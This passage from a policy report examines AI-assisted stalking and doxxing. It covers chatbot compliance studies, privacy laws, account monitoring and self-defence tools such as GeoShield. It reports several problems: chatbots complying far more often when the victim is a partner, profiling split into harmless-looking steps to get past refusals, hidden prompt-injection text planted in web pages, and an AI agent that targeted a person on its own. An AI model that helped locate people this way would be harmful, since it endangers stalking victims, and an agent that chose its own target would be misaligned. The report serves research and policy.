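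Lyu and colleagues then compared pairs of requests that were identical except for the victim, who was a partner in one and a stranger or acquaintance in the other. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. These ratios don't apply to requests in general, because they had deliberately chosen more of the scenarios in which the models had already failed. Claude complied with only 3.4% of requests overall, and most of those answers came with a warning.

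The direction of the effect still matters, because most of the offenders in the published stalking cases already knew their victims. A model may have learned that couples often share their locations and argue about it, and so treat a request about a wife as an ordinary quarrel. But the senders of these requests described behaviour the victim had not consented to, and some mentioned that she had blocked them or consulted a lawyer. The models misapplied the context rule by treating the relationship as a reason for less caution instead of more.

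Correcting a chatbot after it gave harmful answers had no lasting effect. When Lyu and colleagues criticized the answers, the chatbot acknowledged the problem within that conversation, but 96% to 100% of the same requests succeeded again in new conversations.

### What refusals can't stop

A harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely refused when Chen and colleagues' agent divided profiling into small steps. Yang and colleagues raised o3's over-disclosure from 39% to 60% without any trickery, by asking first about the country, then the city and then the place. The model resisted the openly adversarial prompts well, though. A safeguard that screens for suspicious wording can therefore miss an attacker who patiently asks a series of ordinary questions, even if it stops a clumsier one.

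Users can also switch chatbots. Most are free or cheap, so someone refused by three chatbots can still get help if a fourth agrees, as Grok did for Futurism. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its safeguards altogether.

Refusals may still stop some people who act in sudden anger, but they only briefly delay a determined stalker, who has plenty of time. Refusing users' requests also doesn't help when an AI agent picks its own target.

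### Alternatives to a flat no

A model can give a less precise answer, such as naming the country or city in a photo but not the street. That is often enough for someone curious about an old holiday picture, but the name of a town may also be enough for Petra's former partner. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work in which an administrator sets a maximum level of detail for all users. This limit is easy to enforce, but it applies equally to a landmark and a home.

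Sometimes a model can help users achieve their purpose without revealing the information they asked for. In Sherman's test, ChatGPT and Gemini offered to look for a business address, and ChatGPT also offered to draft a message asking the person for their contact details. These alternatives would serve an old friend almost as well, but they don't help a process server, who has to find someone who may not want to receive the papers.

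The model could also ask why the user wants the information, as ChatGPT also did when it invited Sherman to explain his reason so that it could guide him. An honest user can answer in one sentence, and the question may expose a careless abuser, but a careful one will invent a good reason. Prakash and colleagues' results suggest that a stated purpose proves little. A company could instead verify who the user is and open sensitive functions only to people with a professional need, such as process servers or investigators. Graylark moved in this direction when it closed GeoSpy to the public. But a verified user could still search for a former partner, so the company would also need to check what users search for.

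Monitoring whole accounts can reveal a pattern in requests that look harmless one at a time, such as forty questions over a month about a woman's gym, car and new boyfriend. Whether this prevents harm depends on what people decide to do about the warnings. OpenAI reported the Florida man to the FBI, but allegedly restored the San Francisco man's account a day after closing it.

Few users are stalkers, so most warnings would be false. To take invented figures, suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to stalkers, and that a monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,090 accounts, and only about 8% of them would belong to stalkers. The false warnings would probably fall more often on people who are afraid of someone. A frightened woman may ask every day for a month where the same man might be, whether he can see her location and what he will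 do next. A monitor designed to detect an obsession with one person could flag her as a stalker.

Monitoring also requires the company to keep and analyse conversations that users expect to be private. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) shows that many chatbot services already handle such material carelessly. Of the 42 services whose websites it examined, including some for health and legal questions, half sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' exact words. Many also sent users' email addresses, which can link a conversation to a name.

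These leaks came from advertising and analytics code, which a company doesn't need in order to monitor accounts for safety. But a victim can't easily tell which services are careful. A title about finding a tracker in her car would reveal a lot about her, and longer records give hackers more to steal and courts more to demand. The person most likely to read them may be the abuser, if he knows her password or shares her computer. A company can reduce these risks by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only those that a trained reviewer has judged dangerous, but it would miss some of the patterns that emerge slowly, which account-level monitoring is supposed to catch.

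## Law and policy: who should protect the target

A chatbot's refusal protects Petra only from people who use that chatbot. Several other parties could also protect her, and most have some legal duties, though mainly under laws written without AI searches in mind.

| Who acts | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the data | Cheap lookups of a listed address | Use of copies that others already hold |
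| The platform | Bulk collection of posts | Someone reading one account |
| The AI developer | Simple requests through its own products | Open-weight models, and tasks split into harmless-looking steps |
| The user | Some doxxing, if punishment deters | Searches that nobody notices |
| The target | New disclosures of her own | What other people publish about her |

### Data brokers and people-search sites

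Data brokers collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them, and some run people-search sites that copy public records. As Sherman points out, a stalker who wants a paper record has to know roughly where his victim lives and visit a government office, but he may be able to find it on one of these sites with only her name.

California regulates data brokers more closely than most states do. Under its Delete Act of 2023, brokers must register every year with CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. They have to disclose whether they collected data such as immigration status, reproductive health and precise location, and whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says that an incorrect entry costs $200 a day, even if it was an honest mistake. The disclosure lets the public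 learn that a broker sold data to an AI company, though it doesn't prevent the sale.

### California's deletion system

The Delete Act also created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's deletion request to every registered broker. Before DROP, people had to write to hundreds of brokers separately (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*). Some brokers made even this difficult. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) mentions reporters who found code on 35 brokers' deletion pages that kept the pages out of Google's results.

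California residents have been able to submit deletion requests since January 1, 2026, and brokers have had to process them since August 1, according to *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026), from Governor Newsom's office. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), a separate state system first confirms that the person lives in California, and DROP then converts her email address, phone number and other identifiers into codes, called hashes, that state employees can't read. Each broker hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches, so it learns whose data to delete only if it already has a record of that person.

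Brokers must check for requests at least every 45 days, so the system should also cover data they buy later. The law firm Paul Weiss puts the fine for ignoring requests at $200 per request per day. More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, so a broker that ignored all of them could in theory owe $110 million a day.

After about two months of processing, 99% of users had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. These figures don't show what kinds of information the brokers deleted. Information from public records is exempt, and many home addresses come from them. If Petra lived in California, she could see a long list of successful deletions while a people-search site went on selling her address.

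The system has other gaps. Hashes match only if the identifiers are the same, so a broker may miss a record that contains an old phone number and no email address. The 550,000 users are only about 1.4% of Californians, and people in other states can't use DROP. A broker might also decline to register. The fine for not registering is $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, though the broker could owe much more for the requests it failed to process.

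CalPrivacy has begun to enforce the rules. In August 2026 it fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, which had registered late and had allegedly required people to provide the last four digits of their Social Security number to stop the sale of their data. That requirement would have forced someone in hiding to give the broker another identifier to opt out.

A second law will strengthen deletion rights at companies other than brokers. Until now, a business that received a deletion request could keep any data it had obtained from third parties. From January 1, 2027, it will have to delete that data too, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The business may keep a list of people who asked for deletion, so that it doesn't restore their records the next time it buys data.

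In early 2026, four states had data broker laws, but only California let people ask all brokers to delete their data with a single request, according to Mondaq's *Is your business a data broker?* New Jersey's broker law took effect in June. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators have postponed registration until spring and will consider complaints that the law's ban on selling sensitive data is unclear.

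### Daniel's Law and the right to publish an address

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after a gunman killed a federal judge's son at the family's home. The law covers home addresses even when they come from public records. Judges, prosecutors and police officers, among others, can tell a company to stop publishing their home address or unlisted phone number, and can sue if it doesn't comply within ten business days. Since 2024, a company acting for thousands of the people the law protects has filed a large number of suits, many against data brokers.

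The brokers argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects most publication of true information. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that people seeking damages don't have to prove anything about the company's state of mind, such as carelessness. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court considering the brokers' challenge, had hinted that it might strike the law down if it were read this way. Specialists quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* therefore think the state court's ruling will probably end the law.

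The suits have continued in the meantime. A federal judge refused to pause dozens of them in August, according to Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*. In September the Third Circuit declined to halt the exchange of evidence while it considered the challenge, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

On October 27, 2026, another federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal data*, reports that the judges objected because the law restricted speech based on its subject and made brokers liable in a wide range of circumstances. Officials could sue a company without warning it first. The court described the statute as notably different from similar laws in more than a dozen other states, so New Jersey's law, which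 requires a request before a lawsuit, might still survive.

A law that covers only officials and their households would not help a school nurse with a violent former partner. Many US states offer abuse victims a substitute address to use in public records. This keeps a victim's new address out of data brokers' main source, and it raises fewer free-speech problems because nobody has to stop publishing anything. But it doesn't remove old records, and a victim has to know about the programme before she registers to vote or signs a deed.

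### Schools, clubs and employers

Most of what an agent could find about Petra comes from her school, her running club and her sister, and data-broker laws don't cover these sources. Chen and colleagues propose that publishers like these strip hidden data from files, avoid linking a person's profiles without permission, and use initials in announcements that don't need full names. Seven of 49 images their agent collected still contained hidden data such as the camera model and sometimes the location. Fifteen of 49 PDFs revealed the author and the software used to make them.

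Chen and colleagues did not test whether these measures would reduce what an agent finds. Stripping hidden data is still worth doing because it takes a publisher almost no effort. Replacing names with initials would probably help less, because an agent that has the school, the sport and the year can often work out the name.

### Platforms and bulk access

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures work against attackers with many targets. Suppose reading one person's posts takes 50 page views and a platform allows each visitor 1,000 a day. A fraudster using one account would need 250 days to read the posts of 5,000 people, but Petra's former partner could read all of hers in one evening. Such limits would also slow researchers and archivists.

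Lermen and colleagues also recommend testing whether AI agents can identify the people in a dataset before it is released. After Anthropic released its interview transcripts, agents identified several of the scientists in them. Testing before release is useful because nobody can recall a dataset once other people have copied it, but a dataset that passes today may fail against next year's models.

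Platforms have mixed incentives because many now run AI assistants that read their users' posts. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large platforms and found that half explicitly use published posts for their assistants. When the researchers reported privacy problems to the platforms concerned, some didn't reply, and only one indicated that it intended to address them.

### What European law requires of developers

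The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes guesses and false information, so a company's inference that Petra is pregnant is her personal data even if it is wrong. She can ask the company for a copy, have errors corrected and in some circumstances have the data erased.

Data about health, sexual orientation and political opinions get stricter protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly. The case concerned Lithuanian rules that required officials to name their partners in declarations published online, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The ruling is close to Nissenbaum's view of inferred facts. The stricter protection does not cover sensitive data that people have clearly made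 public themselves, but Petra could argue that posting about epilepsy under a pseudonym did not make her own diagnosis public.

The GDPR's definition of personal data also covers more data as identifying people becomes cheaper and faster. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. A forum post that was effectively anonymous in 2020 may therefore count as personal data now.

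However, the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. A former partner who privately asks a chatbot about Petra may fall within that exemption, although he would lose it if he posted the answer publicly. The chatbot company has no such exemption, but regulators may struggle to enforce the law against a company outside Europe. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, €30.5 million. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

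Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images doesn't cover someone who collects pictures of one chosen person. The Act also has no similar ban on identifying anonymous writers from their text or working out where a photo was taken. American frontier AI laws protect a single target even less, since they mostly apply to events with dozens of casualties.

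### Proposals from campaigners

Sherman, writing for EPIC, lists three ways in which chatbot companies contribute to doxxing. Their chatbots can give out an address or explain where else to find one, and the companies lobby to keep the automated collection of public records legal. To stop chatbots from giving out addresses, Sherman wants guidelines from regulators or, failing that, industry standards. He also wants researchers to test more chatbots, including European and Chinese ones. He expects no progress on lobbying, because AI companies rely on the same freedom to collect their training data.

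A rule against giving out private home addresses is the most practical of these ideas, because it covers one narrow type of information that few people have a good reason to get from a chatbot. It would be much harder to stop chatbots from explaining where governments keep property records, because house buyers and reporters also need that information.

Privacy International calls for harmonised approaches to assessing, mitigating and governing the risks of photo geolocation, and points to gaps in accountability. In the case of Petra's kitchen photo, the platform removed the coordinates before publishing it, the developer built a general model and had never seen the picture, and the user only asked a question, so each could blame the others. Common rules would make it harder for a user to avoid one company's safeguards by switching to another company. Privacy International is also concerned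 that platforms might make money from locations they infer from their own users' photos, which a rule about chatbot answers would not prevent.

### Should developers have to report misuse?

Instructing a model to protect privacy is not enough. Chen and colleagues added a system prompt that told four models to refuse privacy-related tasks, and tested it on four stages of their profiling agent's work. The prompt blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. In the other, GPT-4o failed to complete 6.9% of the tasks, but this may overstate the effect because the researchers also counted garbled output as a success for the defense. They propose filters that detect repeated profiling across many requests. Lermen and colleagues also suggest that providers monitor for misuse, despite their doubts about blocking it.

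If monitoring reveals a threat, US law lets a company tell the police when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't clearly require it to. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers two existing models for such a duty. Online services must report child sexual abuse material they find but don't have to look for it. Banks must keep records of customers' transactions and report those above a certain size.

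A duty to report would make other companies do what OpenAI did voluntarily in the Florida case. But if companies only have to report what they find, some may stop looking, or move their models onto users' own devices, where they can't look. A duty to keep records avoids the first problem but is a greater threat to privacy, because chatbot conversations can reveal far more about a person than bank transfers do.

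De Mello Barreto is concerned with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, and one suggested safeguard would bar police from using the records for anything else. Police then could not use evidence that a man was planning to kill his former girlfriend, but removing the safeguard would let them search private conversations for any crime. A narrower duty to report credible threats against a specific person would fit stalking better, although the company would still have to distinguish a plan from a fantasy.

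### Doxxing laws

Several countries have made doxxing a crime, but prosecutors have to prove different things in each.

| Law | What the person did | What else prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (in force since December 2024) | Published or distributed personal data online or by phone | Reasonable people would regard the way it was done as menacing or harassing | 6 years, or 7 if the victims belong to a group attacked for its race, religion, sex or similar |
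| Netherlands (January 2024) | Obtained, spread or shared identifying data | A purpose of frightening the victim, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering the victim's work | 2 years, or more for some victims, such as journalists |
| Hong Kong (October 2021) | Disclosed personal data without the subject's consent | Intent to cause harm, or recklessness about it | 2 years, or 5 if harm resulted |

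The Dutch law is the only one of the three that can apply before anyone publishes anything. If Petra's former partner gets her new address from a chatbot and tells nobody, the Australian and Hong Kong offences don't apply, although he may break other laws once he follows or threatens her. Under the Dutch law, obtaining the address is enough if he did it to frighten her. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, and his chat history might be their best evidence.

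The Australian test is easier to meet when someone posts an address and claims to have meant no harm, because prosecutors don't have to prove a purpose. It might also be easier to apply to someone whose AI agent publishes a person's details without being told to. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh claims not to have chosen him, so a law based on the operator's purpose would be poorly suited to that case. Even under the Australian law, a court would first have to decide whether the operator or only the software had published the post.

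### Can Petra protect herself?

One form of self-defence is to alter a photo so that AI systems misread it while people notice little difference. Liu, Jia and colleagues, in *GeoShield*, describe a tool that does this. An AI model first writes a description of the photo that leaves out all clues to the place. The tool then estimates the geographical part of the image with a subtraction:

z_geo ≈ f(x) − g(T)

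The tool converts the photo and a text description into comparable lists of numbers, and finds revealing objects such as street signs. Over 200 rounds, it adjusts the pixels so that three openly available image models register less of the geography and more of the general scene. No colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The user has no guarantee that the changes will also mislead the commercial model a stalker would use.

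On about 1,600 Street View images, this worked well against three of the four commercial models tested:

| Model | Original photos placed within 25 km | Altered photos placed within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.9% | 13.0% |

The protection also survived blurring and the compression that platforms apply to uploads. But Gemini 2.5 still placed altered photos within 25 km more than half as often as it did the originals. The alterations probably carried over less well to the way Gemini processes images. Greater skill at locating places doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4.1 was slightly better on the original photos.

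All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a test of GeoShield on the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also did not test it against agents that use reverse image search, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for photo geolocation. The Gemini result shows that protection can vary greatly between models. Petra also can't update a photo that someone has already saved, so the alteration has to work against every future model an attacker might use.

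GeoShield is also impractical for most people. Liu and colleagues ran it on four data-centre graphics processors and used GPT-4o to write the descriptions. To copy that set-up, Petra would have to send an AI company the unprotected photo of the view from her kitchen, so she would do better to leave the photo offline.

Hidden text in web pages has worked even less well. Chen and colleagues added false facts meant to corrupt the profile and instructions telling AI systems to ignore their task. Neither method succeeded more than 0.23% of the time. This defence is unlikely to improve, because criminals use hidden instructions to hijack other people's agents, so AI companies train their models to ignore them. False details in the visible text worked better in Wen and Li's tests, but Petra can't falsify her symptoms and still get useful advice from the forum.

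Legal requests worked better than technical tricks. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers send erasure requests, using the agent's report as evidence, and publishers removed the original pages and the copies. Chen and colleagues don't say how many requests failed. An audit like this seems the most useful thing a worried person can do now, because it identifies which pages matter, but removal still depends on the publisher being willing or legally obliged to delete them.

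Data brokers and AI developers should carry more of the burden of protection than the target. They can protect many people with one change, and they profit from the systems that create the risk. Much of the information about a target comes from other people, and an attacker needs only one mistake in her own photos and posts. The people most at risk may also have the least time and money to protect themselves. Self-defence is still worth teaching to people in immediate danger, who can't wait for a court or a regulator.

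### What stricter rules would cost

Journalists use addresses and property records to find witnesses and to check whether an official owns a house he could not have afforded on his salary. A ban on combining public records would make this work harder, and wealthy people with something to hide would probably be among the first to use it. European law requires member states to make exemptions for journalism. A rule limited to the current home addresses of private people would not affect most of this reporting.

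Banks and landlords compare addresses and past records to detect false identities. California's Delete Act therefore exempts businesses to the extent that federal laws on credit reports and financial privacy already cover them. The exemption preserves many fraud checks, but some companies may keep a person's address after she has asked every broker to delete it.

Some rules could harm the people they are meant to protect. A woman seeking a protective order may need her abuser's address to have the papers served, and she may want to know which streets to avoid. If she posts his name and photo to warn other women, he could complain that she has doxxed him. Under the Australian test, the outcome would depend on whether reasonable people found her post menacing or harassing. The Dutch test, which requires a purpose, protects her better if her aim was to warn others. But it also makes it easier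 for him to post her address and claim he only wanted someone to check that she was safe.
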